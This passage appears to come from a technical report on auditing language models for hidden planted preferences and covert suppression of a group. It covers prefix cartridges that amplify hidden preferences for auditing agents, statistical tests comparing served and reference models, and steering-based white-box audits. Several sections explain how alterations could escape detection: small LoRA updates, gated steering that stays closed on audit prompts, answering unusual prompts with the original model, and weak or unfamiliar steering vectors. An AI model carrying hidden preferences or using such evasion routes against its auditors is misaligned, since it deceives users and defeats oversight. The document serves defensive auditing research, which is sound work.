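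A perfect imitation would hide the preference as well as the suspect model does, but a cartridge is too small to imitate everything. Talaei and colleagues divide the change in the logarithm of each token's probability into two parts:

Δ = Δ_bias + Δ_res

Δ_bias pushes the same few words in the same direction on many prompts, and Δ_res contains many scattered changes. If Δ_bias raises "owl" by 0.5 on an unrelated prompt and Δ_res lowers it by 0.4, the suspect model is only slightly more likely to mention owls. A cartridge that learns only the consistent part raises "owl" by the full 0.5. This works only if the masking is scattered, because a cartridge would also learn a consistent tendency to avoid the word.

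Two auditing agents then questioned each model in 30 sessions. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which they named the planted preference.

| Model | Owl, Petri | Owl, AuditBench agent | Fanta, Petri | Fanta, AuditBench agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37 | 13 | 33 | 17 |
| Original model with cartridge | 70 | 30 | 100 | 67 |
| Original model with LoRA | 10 | 6 | 47 | 20 |
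| Original model, fully retrained | 17 | 11 | 47 | 40 |

LoRA trains a compact change to the weights instead of adding vectors before the prompt. The models trained with LoRA and with full retraining both learned to prefer Fanta, naming it in 70% and 74% of answers to direct questions, compared with 50% for the suspect model. But they also learned not to mention this preference elsewhere, so the agents found it less often than with the cartridge.

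Limited capacity only partly explains the cartridge's advantage. Among cartridges of 4 to 64 tokens, the 16-token one amplified the preference most, as the theory predicts. But when the researchers varied the LoRA adapter's rank from 1 to 256, Petri's success rate stayed between 33% and 47%. They attribute the cartridge's advantage partly to having planted the preference by giving the teacher an instruction. A model stores an instruction as the same kind of vectors that a cartridge contains, so the cartridge can in effect recover it. The advantage may not extend to preferences planted by steering or weight editing, which do not start from an instruction.

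The measurements also support the theory only in part. In the owl model, the eight strongest components of Δ contained 86% of the shift towards owl words but only 51% of the total change, so the preference was concentrated in a few components. Their share of the owl shift would have to exceed 100% to show that removing the other components made the preference stronger.

The cartridge also worked in other conditions. It raised Petri's success rate to 100% when the teacher's instruction described the owl or the drink without naming it. In versions of Qwen3 4B, it raised the rate from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. After a model that preferred owls was trained further on mathematics, Petri still found the preference in 28 of 30 sessions with the cartridge. Petri had found it in all 30 sessions before that training, compared with 70% in the main experiment, so results may vary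 considerably from one run to another.

The agents had some help, since they were told that the model might have a hidden preference, and one of Petri's five starting instructions suggested asking about topics such as drinks, animals and brands. They also raised false alarms, concluding in about a quarter of sessions that the model favoured nuclear power, a preference nobody had planted. Talaei and colleagues therefore recommend looking for findings that recur across sessions instead of trusting a single session. They also suggest training several sizes of cartridge and reporting the strongest result, but this creates more chances for a false alarm. An auditor should run the same procedure on a model with no planted preference to measure how often it raises false alarms.

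*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two other ways to amplify the difference between a further-trained model and the original. One keeps only the strongest direction of the weight change, and the other exaggerates the differences between the two models' logits during text generation.

### Does a hidden bias always affect unrelated prompts?

The cartridge learns from everyday prompts, so it can amplify a bias only if the bias affects the model's probabilities on those prompts. Talaei and colleagues assume that it always does, because training cannot perfectly confine its effects to one topic. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained support this assumption. Although the training penalised changes on ordinary chats, the models still diverged from the original by 0.002 to 0.004 per token, and those with fewer loyalty examples by about 0.02. Nobody has reported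 trying a cartridge on these models, so it is unclear whether such small differences are enough for it to amplify.

Gated steering violates the assumption. If a hard gate stays closed on all 5,000 prompts, the divergence is zero from the start and the cartridge has nothing to learn. This is an inference from the gate's definition, not an experimental result.

Real gates sometimes open by mistake. Herbster and colleagues leave a token's activations unchanged if they lie on the honest side of a threshold, but in Llama 3.3 70B many tokens in neutral prompts fell near or below it, so one version of their method changed ordinary answers and lowered the model's scores on general tests. The gates that Lee and colleagues built opened on an estimated 0.6% to 7% of harmless prompts in six models, which would be 30 to 350 of the 5,000. The steering would act at full strength on those prompts, but it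 is unknown whether a cartridge could learn it from so few. An auditor could improve the odds by adding prompts about many different communities, parties and regions, since the target would only have to be among them.

Ordinary weight edits fit the assumption better because they have no gate and slightly change most answers. But Talaei and colleagues warn that the effects of a direct edit may spread over many components, which would weaken the amplification.

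Suppression is also harder to spot with this method than a preference. An amplified preference for Fanta is easy to spot because the model keeps mentioning Fanta. If a cartridge amplified the suppression of the Tolari, the invented community from earlier sections, the model would mention them even less, and few people would notice because the group rarely comes up anyway. The auditor would have to ask the original and amplified models the same questions about many communities and look for the one whose answers had weakened most.

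## Comparing a served model with a reference copy

An auditor who has a reference model, a copy known to be unmodified, can compare it with the served model without first training an adapter to amplify the difference. The auditor gives both models the same prompts and uses a statistical test to check whether their answers could have come from the same model. Such tests can detect that a company has changed its model, but most do not show whether the change affects one group more than others. A paired audit can show that one group fares worse, but not whether the original model has the same disparity. An auditor with a reference model can combine the two methods.

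### Do two sets of answers come from the same model?

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the comparison as a two-sample problem. The auditor sees only samples of each model's answers to a set of prompts, and tests the hypothesis that the reference model and the served model have the same distribution of answers. The reference samples can come from published weights or from the same service at an earlier date.

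Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so counting exact matches would take far too many samples. The researchers instead used a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. Theirs counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The distance between the models is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

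Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the served model, and E is an average. If the models are the same, answers resemble each other as much across models as within one, so the distance is zero. In the one-word example from the first section, one model answers "excellent" 73% of the time and the other 27%, and both otherwise answer "adequate". Two answers from the same model match 60.6% of the time and two from different models match 39.4% of the time, so the MMD is 0.606 + 0.606 − 2 × 0.394, or about 0.42.

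The researchers repeatedly calculated the distance between two samples from the reference to find out how large it could be by chance. They then tested the method on models they had compressed by storing the weights less precisely, or watermarked by nudging word choices into a hidden pattern, using 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test's median power (its probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%.

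They then audited 31 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version, and eleven did. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. These results show that undisclosed differences are common, but cost-cutting or faulty settings could explain all of them.

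### One letter and its log probabilities

Sampling whole answers is expensive, and it discards information when the service can return log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, because servers process requests in changing batches and on different hardware. The test therefore compares averages over several requests, typically ten per model:

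S = (1/T) · Σ |ā₁(t) − ā₂(t)|

T is the number of distinct tokens in the returned lists, and ā₁(t) and ā₂(t) are the average log probabilities of token t in the two models. If a token is missing from one list, the test gives it the lowest value in that list. In the "excellent" example, the two tokens have log probabilities of −0.31 and −1.31 in one model and the reverse in the other, so S = 1.0.

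A permutation test then checks whether S is larger than chance would produce. It pools the 20 results, then repeatedly shuffles them into two groups of ten and recalculates S. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the original.

The researchers compared this test with two older ones on TinyChange, their benchmark of 290 slightly altered models. The AUC is the probability that a test scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

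| Test | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals for the first and last rows overlap, so the accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. Log probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary further training on one example.

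This test and the others did much worse on LoRA, the compact form of further training described in the previous section. LoRA changed the weights far less than ordinary training did. In the smallest model, 256 steps of LoRA moved them about as far as one ordinary step. A company that wanted to avoid detection could therefore choose small, constrained updates, although an update that visibly suppresses a topic would presumably have to be larger than the smallest ones in the benchmark.

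The researchers also monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. At a 5% false positive rate, hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so the researchers reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected models with published weights. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied to questions about earlier suspected changes but would not give details.

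### Tests that need only text

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the token with the highest score. But on some prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are practically tied, and the choice between them depends on small variations on the server. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it chooses the same token every time.

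The auditor finds border inputs by sending random one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. The auditor records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later compares them with three new answers to each. If two tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed, the three new answers to a prompt are identical one time in four, but this happens on all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand. On a version of TinyChange, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing, also at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67.

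Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, where the provider Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

A provider could learn to recognise unusual prompts like these and answer them with the original model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoided this by using real users' prompts and sending each only once. For every prompt, the auditor generates 100 answers with the reference model and scores all 101 answers by how far down the reference's list of likely next tokens each chosen token was. The served answer's position among the others gives a percentile. If the models are identical, percentiles from many prompts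 should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

where n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest percentile. With four prompts, an even spread would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

Zhu and colleagues let the provider use an altered model for only a share of requests and averaged the test's power over all shares from 0% to 100%. With 100 prompts, average power was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden instructions that remove a model's safeguards and 0.39 to 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits. For 8-bit compression, average power was at most 0.13, close to the false positive rate in most cases.

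### Honest differences that look like tampering

Providers that serve the right model may still use different temperatures, hidden instructions or text formatting, and sensitive tests detect these differences too. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test rejected one provider's Mistral model every time because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

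*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by comparing the served model with a whole range of legitimate configurations. When the researchers calibrated the MMD and rank tests to tolerate this range, neither could detect a provider that used a substitute model for 10% of 200 requests. Their own test calculates how surprising each answer is to the reference model:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

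The test calculates the surprise of an answer by adding up the negative log probabilities of its tokens. It then chooses the single temperature that brings the sum of the z-scores closest to zero, which corrects for shifts that affect all answers alike. It counts the answers with z-scores above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the legitimate configurations would produce.

On 26 honest endpoints, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. It had at least 69% power to detect 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings, but no power in one, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. Because the test tolerates ordinary differences in temperature, it might miss suppression by ungated steering, which could shift all answers alike and resemble such a difference.

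### What these tests would see of suppression

None of these experiments included representation-level suppression, so the following table gives expectations based on the mechanisms and related results.

| Change to the served model | Unrelated prompts | Prompts about the group |
|---|---|---|
| Ungated steering vector | Probably detectable | Probably detectable |
| Broad further training | Probably detectable | Probably detectable |
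| Small weight edit | Uncertain | More likely |
| Gated steering | Nothing while the gate is closed | Detectable if the gate opens and the effect is large enough |

The best evidence for the second row comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who trained a Llama model further on computer code. After one pass through the training data, their test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles with more than 50% power.

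A gated vector fits the formula that Zhu and colleagues use for a provider that sometimes substitutes another model:

served(y | x) = (1 − q(x)) · reference(y | x) + q(x) · altered(y | x)

Here q(x) is the probability that prompt x goes to the altered model. For a hard gate, q(x) is 1 when the gate opens and 0 otherwise. The experiments used the same q for every prompt, so the tests eventually detected even a low rate. If q(x) is 0 on every prompt the auditor sends, no test can detect the altered model. A prompt containing only the letter "x" and a random border input are therefore poor choices for finding a gate, because they are unlikely to open it.

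A gate's false triggers might still make it detectable. At the 0.6% to 7% false trigger rates estimated earlier for Lee and colleagues' gates, between 1 and 14 of 200 ordinary prompts would activate the steering. But *API-TAIL* reports that its power to detect 5% substitution at this sample size ranged from 0% to 96%, and a steered model may be harder to detect than a substituted one. Its blander answers could even be more likely under the reference model than normal answers, and the test counts only answers that are less likely.

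The auditor can do better by putting the suspected topic in the prompt. Log probability tracking also works with prompts other than the letter "x", and prompts of up to 33 tokens worked slightly better in the original experiments. An auditor could replace the "x" with a short question about the Tolari, the invented community from earlier sections. Border inputs could also mention the group, for example by asking for a yes-or-no decision on a Tolari applicant's borderline application, although nobody appears to have tried this.

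In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) collected a model's answers to five general questions about a sensitive topic, either politics or religion, then changed its hidden instructions and collected the answers again. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and a permutation test compared the average vectors. In the political experiment, the new instructions were to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it. The test missed at most one of 62 such changes in each of three models, even though the questions never referred to the theory. In an experiment that switched between the real instructions of xAI's Grok 4 and a version biased towards conservative Christianity, the test detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarm in 13 controls.

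Hidden instructions accompany every prompt, so they are more like an ungated vector than a gated one. Kröger and Barkett also warn that a typing error in the instructions can trigger the test.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, reduced this problem by scoring one behaviour, such as toxicity, and ignoring other differences. They also let the auditor set a tolerance ε for small changes. Their test works like a series of bets that the two models' scores differ. The auditor starts with 1 unit of money, and after each prompt multiplies it by

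(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b and b′ are the two models' scores and φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how to bet. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop once it does. When the researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. An auditor looking for suppression could score how many of an application's facts each answer mentions.

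### Subtracting one gap from another

A change in how a model describes the Tolari could be part of a general decline, while a gap between the Tolari and the Verani could already exist in the original model. To separate these explanations, the auditor measures the gap between the communities in both models and subtracts one from the other:

D = (T_s − V_s) − (T_r − V_r)

T and V are the rates of incomplete assessments for Tolari and Verani applications, and the subscripts s and r stand for the served and reference models.

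Suppose the auditor writes 900 applications, makes a Tolari and a Verani version of each, and sends both versions to both models.

| Incomplete assessments | Served model | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolari | 270 (30%) | 198 (22%) | 8 points |
| Verani | 180 (20%) | 162 (18%) | 2 points |
| Gap | 10 points | 4 points | 6 points |

An audit of the served model alone would show a ten-point gap, but the reference also has a four-point gap, perhaps because its training data contained little about the Tolari. Comparing the two models on Tolari applications alone would show an eight-point decline, but the Verani also decline by two points. Subtracting either the reference gap or the Verani decline leaves six points that are specific to the Tolari in the served model.

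The reference copy would itself fail an ordinary paired audit. If 20% of its pairs are discordant, 108 favour the Verani and 72 favour the Tolari. McNemar's statistic is then 36² / 180 = 7.2, above the threshold of 3.84. Unless auditors subtract the reference's bias from the served model's, they could accuse a company of suppression because of a bias in a model it had not changed.

The subtraction also removes some errors caused by the audit. Vohra and Ravikiran found that an application's place in a list could matter as much as the applicant's name. If both models favour the first position equally and see the applications in the same order, the effect cancels out.

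The comparison also misses suppression that is already in the reference copy. If a company edits a model before publishing its weights, the served and published versions share the edit, and the difference between them, D, is zero. A test of DeepSeek's service against DeepSeek's own published weights could reveal what the service adds, but not the censorship in the weights.

A general decline does not always cancel out either. Suppose the reference gives incomplete assessments for 24% of Tolari applications and 16% of Verani ones, and a compressed version raises both rates by half, to 36% and 24%. The gap grows from eight points to twelve, so D is four points, although nobody targeted the Tolari. The auditor should therefore calculate D for many other pairs of communities and see whether the Tolari result stands out.

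The closest published method compares internal representations instead of answers. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures how far additional training moves the model's representation of a group towards negative attributes, relative to the base model. This requires access to the activations. According to the paper, a shift in representations is not in itself evidence of discriminatory behaviour.

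### The cost in sample size

Subtracting a second gap adds a second source of random error. With the pair scores of +1, −1 and 0 from the section on sample size, the number of applications needed for 80% power is approximately

n = 7.85 · (v_s + v_r − 2c) / D²

where v_s and v_r are the variances of the pair scores in the two models, c is their covariance, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)² before rounding. In the example, v_s = 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19 and v_r = 0.20 − 0.04² ≈ 0.198. If the scores are independent, c = 0 and the auditor needs about 850 applications. With 900, the 95% interval for D runs from 1.9 to 10.1 points, so the auditor could be fairly confident that the difference exists but not of its size.

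The next table assumes that 20% of pairs are discordant in each model and that the reference has no gap of its own.

| Gap to detect | Applications, served model only | Applications, with reference | Answers in total, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 307 | 1,228 |
| 5 points | 626 | 1,248 | 4,992 |
| 2 points | 3,923 | 7,842 | 31,368 |

The auditor needs about twice as many applications and four times as many answers. Both numbers fall if the two models tend to treat the same applications unequally. With a correlation of 0.3 between the models' pair scores, the auditor in the example needs about 590 applications instead of 850.

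An auditor who runs the reference locally can also query it many times at little cost, as Zhu and colleagues do. If the reference's discordant pairs are purely random, averaging many answers to each application removes nearly all of the reference's variance, and about 415 applications are enough. Log probabilities also reduce variance. If the model begins its answer with a yes-or-no recommendation, the auditor can compare the probability of "yes" instead of a single random answer.

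### Where a reference can come from

| Who serves the model | Possible reference | What the comparison would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A company hosting an open-weight model | The published weights | Suppression already in the weights |
| A reseller of a closed model | The developer's own service | Anything the developer did |
| The developer of a closed model | Answers collected earlier | Changes made before the collection |
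| A company with a certified model | The certified version | Suppression present at certification |

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked resellers' models to make simple choices, such as picking a letter, number or colour, and compared the frequencies of the answers with those from a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own. They tested 16 models, including closed ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with five prompts repeated 50 times each. With this many queries, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for the four models in their cost analysis, and an audit cost less than five cents. But the test can't detect a change made by the developer if it also appears in the reference.

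A closed model has no public copy. The auditor can use its earlier answers as a reference, but only if someone collected them before the change. Those answers cover only the prompts someone sent, and once the company has replaced the old model, nobody can query it about a community missing from the collection.

Auditors could build an archive in advance. Covering 100 communities, with 1,250 applications each and a matched comparison for every application, would take 250,000 prompts. At the half-cent price assumed in the section on sample size, that would cost $1,250, excluding writing the prompts and scoring the responses. The archive would need renewing with every model release, and even legitimate updates would produce differences. Richter and colleagues suggest a more durable arrangement, in which a regulator certifies a model and regularly compares the deployed version with it. The certified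 version would have to remain available, and the regulator would still need prompts that trigger the suppression.

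## What access to the weights adds

An auditor who can only send prompts has to evoke a group through wording. With the weights, the auditor can change the model's internal representation of the group directly and see whether the decision changes. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) audited the same decisions both ways and, in several cases, found a much larger effect with the internal test than with paired prompts. The paper studied gender and racial bias in open models, not suppression, but an auditor could use the same method to look for a penalty on one community.

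### Turning a concept up and down

To find a direction for gender, the researchers ran sentences with masculine or feminine associations through the model. They gave each sentence a disparity score, the difference between the probabilities the model assigned to the feminine and the masculine answer. They subtracted the average activation of neutral sentences, then compared the activations of the feminine and masculine sentences, weighting each by its score so that strongly gendered sentences counted for more than ambiguous ones. They used held-out sentences to choose the layer and the length of the vector.

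They then changed the activations h of every token, much as Cyberey and Evans had done to vary refusal:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, with ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

Here v̂ is the gender direction with length 1, v is the same direction after scaling, and h₀ is the average activation of neutral sentences. The formula replaces the text's own gender signal with a chosen amount, from λ = −1 (masculine) to λ = 1 (feminine). For example, let v̂ = (1, 0), v = (2, 0), h₀ = (1, 2) and h = (4, 3). Then ρ = 3, the neutral point is (1, 3), and the edited activation moves from (−1, 3) at λ = −1 to (3, 3) at λ = 1.

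The prompts left out the applicant's gender. The researchers repeated each decision at eleven values of λ and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of the line is the sensitivity score. If the probability of a bad credit rating falls steadily from 45% at λ = −1 to 35% at λ = 1, the score is −5 percentage points. A model passes if the score is smaller than a threshold the auditor chooses.

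A straight line fits gradual bias better than suppression that starts at a threshold. Suppose a grant application scores 8 until λ reaches 0.8, and 6 from there on. The fitted slope is only −0.8, although the applicant loses two points, so an auditor looking for suppression should also plot the results. The auditor still has to name the concept in advance. For the Tolari, the invented community from earlier sections, that means collecting texts that the model associates with them, and a model may have only a weak representation of a small group.

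### The same decisions from outside and inside

Cyberey and colleagues used four simulated tasks.

| Task | Material | Decision | What the paired prompts varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 500 pairs of sentences spoken by a defendant | Convict or acquit; life or death sentence | African American or mainstream American dialect |
| Credit | 1,000 German loan applicants | Good or bad risk | Stated gender |
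| Admissions | Applicants with grades, activities and references | Admit or not | First name |
| Medicine | Medical examination questions | One of four answers | The patient's gender or ethnicity |

The tests covered three general models with 7 to 8 billion weights, plus a specialised legal, financial or medical model where one fitted the task. In admissions and medicine, both methods mostly found differences below one percentage point. This matters because a method that found bias everywhere could not show where bias was present.

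The two methods gave different results for credit and trials. When the prompt stated gender, Llama 3.1 8B rated women as bad risks 0.69 points less often than men, but its internal score was −5.11. The figures are not quite on the same scale, because the first is the difference between two groups and the second is the change per unit of λ, whose full range is two units.

The conviction results disagree more sharply. Positive numbers in the table mean more convictions for Black defendants, in percentage points.

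| Model | Paired prompts, dialect | Paired prompts, race stated | Internal, first vector | Internal, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul 7B (legal) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues built the first vector from sentences in the two dialects and the second from texts in which people wrote as members of different racial groups. The two vectors agree on direction in every row, whereas the answers to the paired prompts varied greatly depending on how the prompts signalled race. They conclude that the internal method is more robust.

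That is fair for three of the models, but Saul's score fell by three quarters with the second vector. The researchers attribute this to the vectors' different layers and scaling. The first vector may also capture dialect as much as race, since it came from the same collections as the test sentences. Users also reach a model through prompts, so if stating a defendant's race lowers convictions by 14 points, they will see that effect on such prompts whatever the internal score.

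### Checking the result with names

The researchers returned to paired prompts, this time with a stronger signal, to test whether the internal credit scores reflected a real risk. They took first names from American birth records, calculated the share of babies with each name who were girls, and replaced the stated gender in the loan applications with these names. The names' positions along the internal gender direction correlated with those shares at 0.70 to 0.82, so the direction did represent something close to gender.

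The table shows the gap in bad ratings, in points. Negative numbers mean that women received fewer.

| Model | Gender stated | Names at least 90% one sex | Names 100% one sex | Internal, first vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −1.26 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −1.02 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.30 or −1.78 | −1.03 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −0.44 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

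(The paper gives two different figures for Qwen with gender stated.)

With the most strongly gendered names, Llama's gap came close to its internal score. Fin-Llama3, the financial model, appeared to rate women worse when the prompt stated gender, but with names the gap reversed and matched the internal test. An outsider with better prompts could therefore have found the bias that the internal test pointed to.

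The confirmation has limits. The gaps shrink to about a point or less when the check includes names occasionally used for the other sex, so most applicants would face a smaller effect than the internal score suggests. Names used for only one sex may also differ in the age or ethnicity they suggest. The researchers ran this check only for credit, so Saul's 19.66 has no comparable support.

They also checked whether steering disturbed other parts of the decision. For each variable in the loan application, such as credit history, they calculated the share of the variation in ratings that it explained. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, compared with 0.02 for stating gender and 0.07 for adding names. By this measure, steering had little effect on how the rest of the application influenced the ratings.

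### States that no prompt produces

A sceptic could still object that steering puts the model into an artificial state, so its decisions under steering may reveal little about its ordinary decisions. A surgeon who stimulates a patient's brain may likewise cause a reaction that never occurs in the patient's daily life.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives this objection a mathematical basis. The function that maps prompts to activations would be surjective if every possible activation came from some prompt. But there are only finitely many prompts of a given length, while activations can vary continuously, so almost all possible activations don't come from any prompt. The paper proves that steering almost surely results in activations that no prompt can produce.

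As a one-dimensional analogy, suppose we mark a billion random points on a line, one for each prompt, and then move one of them by some distance. It may land very close to another point, but the probability that it lands exactly on one is zero.

The proof must account for the vector and the marks coming from the same model. It treats the squared distance between the steered activations for one prompt and the natural activations for another as a function of the model's weights. For common designs, this function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights for which the distance is not zero. A model that started from random weights therefore has probability zero of an exact match, and ordinary training keeps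 that probability at zero.

The theorem covers random vectors and the common kind that subtracts one group's average activation from another's. Someone could design a vector that makes the model's activations match another prompt's at one token, but they would almost surely differ at the next. The vectors of Cyberey and colleagues involve an extra projection, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, though similar reasoning probably applies.

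Experiments on three small models matched the theory. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on unsteered text but failed at the first token on steered text. When the researchers chose the nearest tokens instead, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

The theorem concerns exact equality of internal states. It does not cover near-matches or computer rounding, although the experiments gave similar results on a model compressed to 4 bits. It also does not mean that the text reveals steering, because an outsider sees only tokens, and very different activations can lead to the same ones. Mishra and colleagues produced nearly the same visible behaviour in Llama 3.2 1B through two different internal routes. The model complied with 16% of harmful requests normally, 98% when steered and 96% when they made its answer begin with "Here".

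The routes do not always give the same result. A version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training complied with 91% of the requests when steered, but with none when its answer began with "Here". An auditor who had only the steering result would have overestimated the risk from this prompt. A good approach, illustrated by the name test for credit, is to treat a high internal score as a lead and then look for realistic prompts that produce the same gap.

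### Can a model report its own steering?

If steering leaves the model in a state that no prompt produces, the model might be able to detect the steering. Rivera and Africa tested this in *Steering Awareness*. They added a vector for a concept, such as London, at the last token of a prompt and asked the model whether anyone had injected a thought and what it was. They then trained seven models on 500 concepts to answer correctly and tested them on 121 others.

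| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

In the main test, none of the models reported an injection when there was none. In a separate test of where to inject the vector, Gemma falsely reported an injection 4% to 6% of the time.

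Detection depends on the vector's strength and direction. Gemma detected almost no vectors at half their original length, 56% at full length and 94% at double length. It also recognised only vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those in its training. When the researchers built vectors by principal component analysis, detection fell to 1%. The conditional steering method of Lee and colleagues also uses principal component analysis, though on different examples, so a detector of this kind might miss it. A company that knew how the detector worked could try to avoid detection by using a weak vector or one that pointed in an unfamiliar direction.

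An outside auditor cannot use this method without the company's help. Before training, the models almost never detected the vector, so asking a public chatbot whether someone is steering it will reveal little. Training requires the weights, and an auditor who has them can train only their own copy, while the steering acts on the copy the company serves. The company would have to load the auditor's version into its own system, leave the steering on, and let the auditor ask about the suspected topic, since the model has no steering to detect while the gate is closed.

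The company would also have good reasons not to serve such a model to customers. After training, Gemma's score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the training at 90% strength kept detection intact but raised the score only to 33.2%. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%. Detecting steering also did not protect the models from it. In five of them, steering towards a wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the training than before.

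### Preferences behind a refusal

Steering can also remove behaviour, such as refusal, that keeps an auditor from getting an answer. If a model refuses to compare groups at all, a paired audit finds two refusals and no gap. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2026) investigates what such refusals might hide. In its Silenced Bias Benchmark, a model must choose which of ten groups is most likely to fit a description, such as a strong job candidate or a healthcare scammer. The benchmark combines 30 descriptions, 16 ways of dividing people into groups and 10 wordings, for 4,800 questions.

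The researchers computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests, then either removed it from the activations or subtracted it at one layer. The table shows the share of questions for which they got at least one valid answer.

| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.8% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 48.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 27.5% | 99.0% |
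| Qwen 14B | 12.9% | 94.3% |

All ten models in the study chose some groups more often than others. Steered Llama 3.1 8B chose Americans as the strongest job candidates in about 91% of answers, compared with the 10% expected from an even choice. Qwen 14B picked overweight people for most of the negative descriptions.

It is hard to show that steering uncovered these preferences rather than created them. Himelstein and colleagues checked that the requests used to find the refusal direction did not mention social groups. They also ran an established bias test on Llama 3.1 8B with and without steering, and the scores changed little (for age, from 43.0 to 40.7). But steering lowered refusals on that test only from 73% to 69%, while elsewhere it turned most refusals into answers, so this was a weak test of its effects. The preference questions also force a choice, so a model has to name one nationality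 even if it would treat applicants from all ten alike when assessing them separately.

The method is most useful for detecting suppression when a company has trained a model to refuse a topic. An inspector could remove the refusal direction, run both the Verani and the Tolari prompts, and compare the answers. It would help less with omission, where the model answers politely but leaves out the audited accounts.

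### Describing activations in words

Both methods require the auditor to choose a concept first. A newer one describes whatever the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model at Anthropic. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

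L = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

where V writes the text and R rebuilds the activation. A text that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. The finished pairs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.
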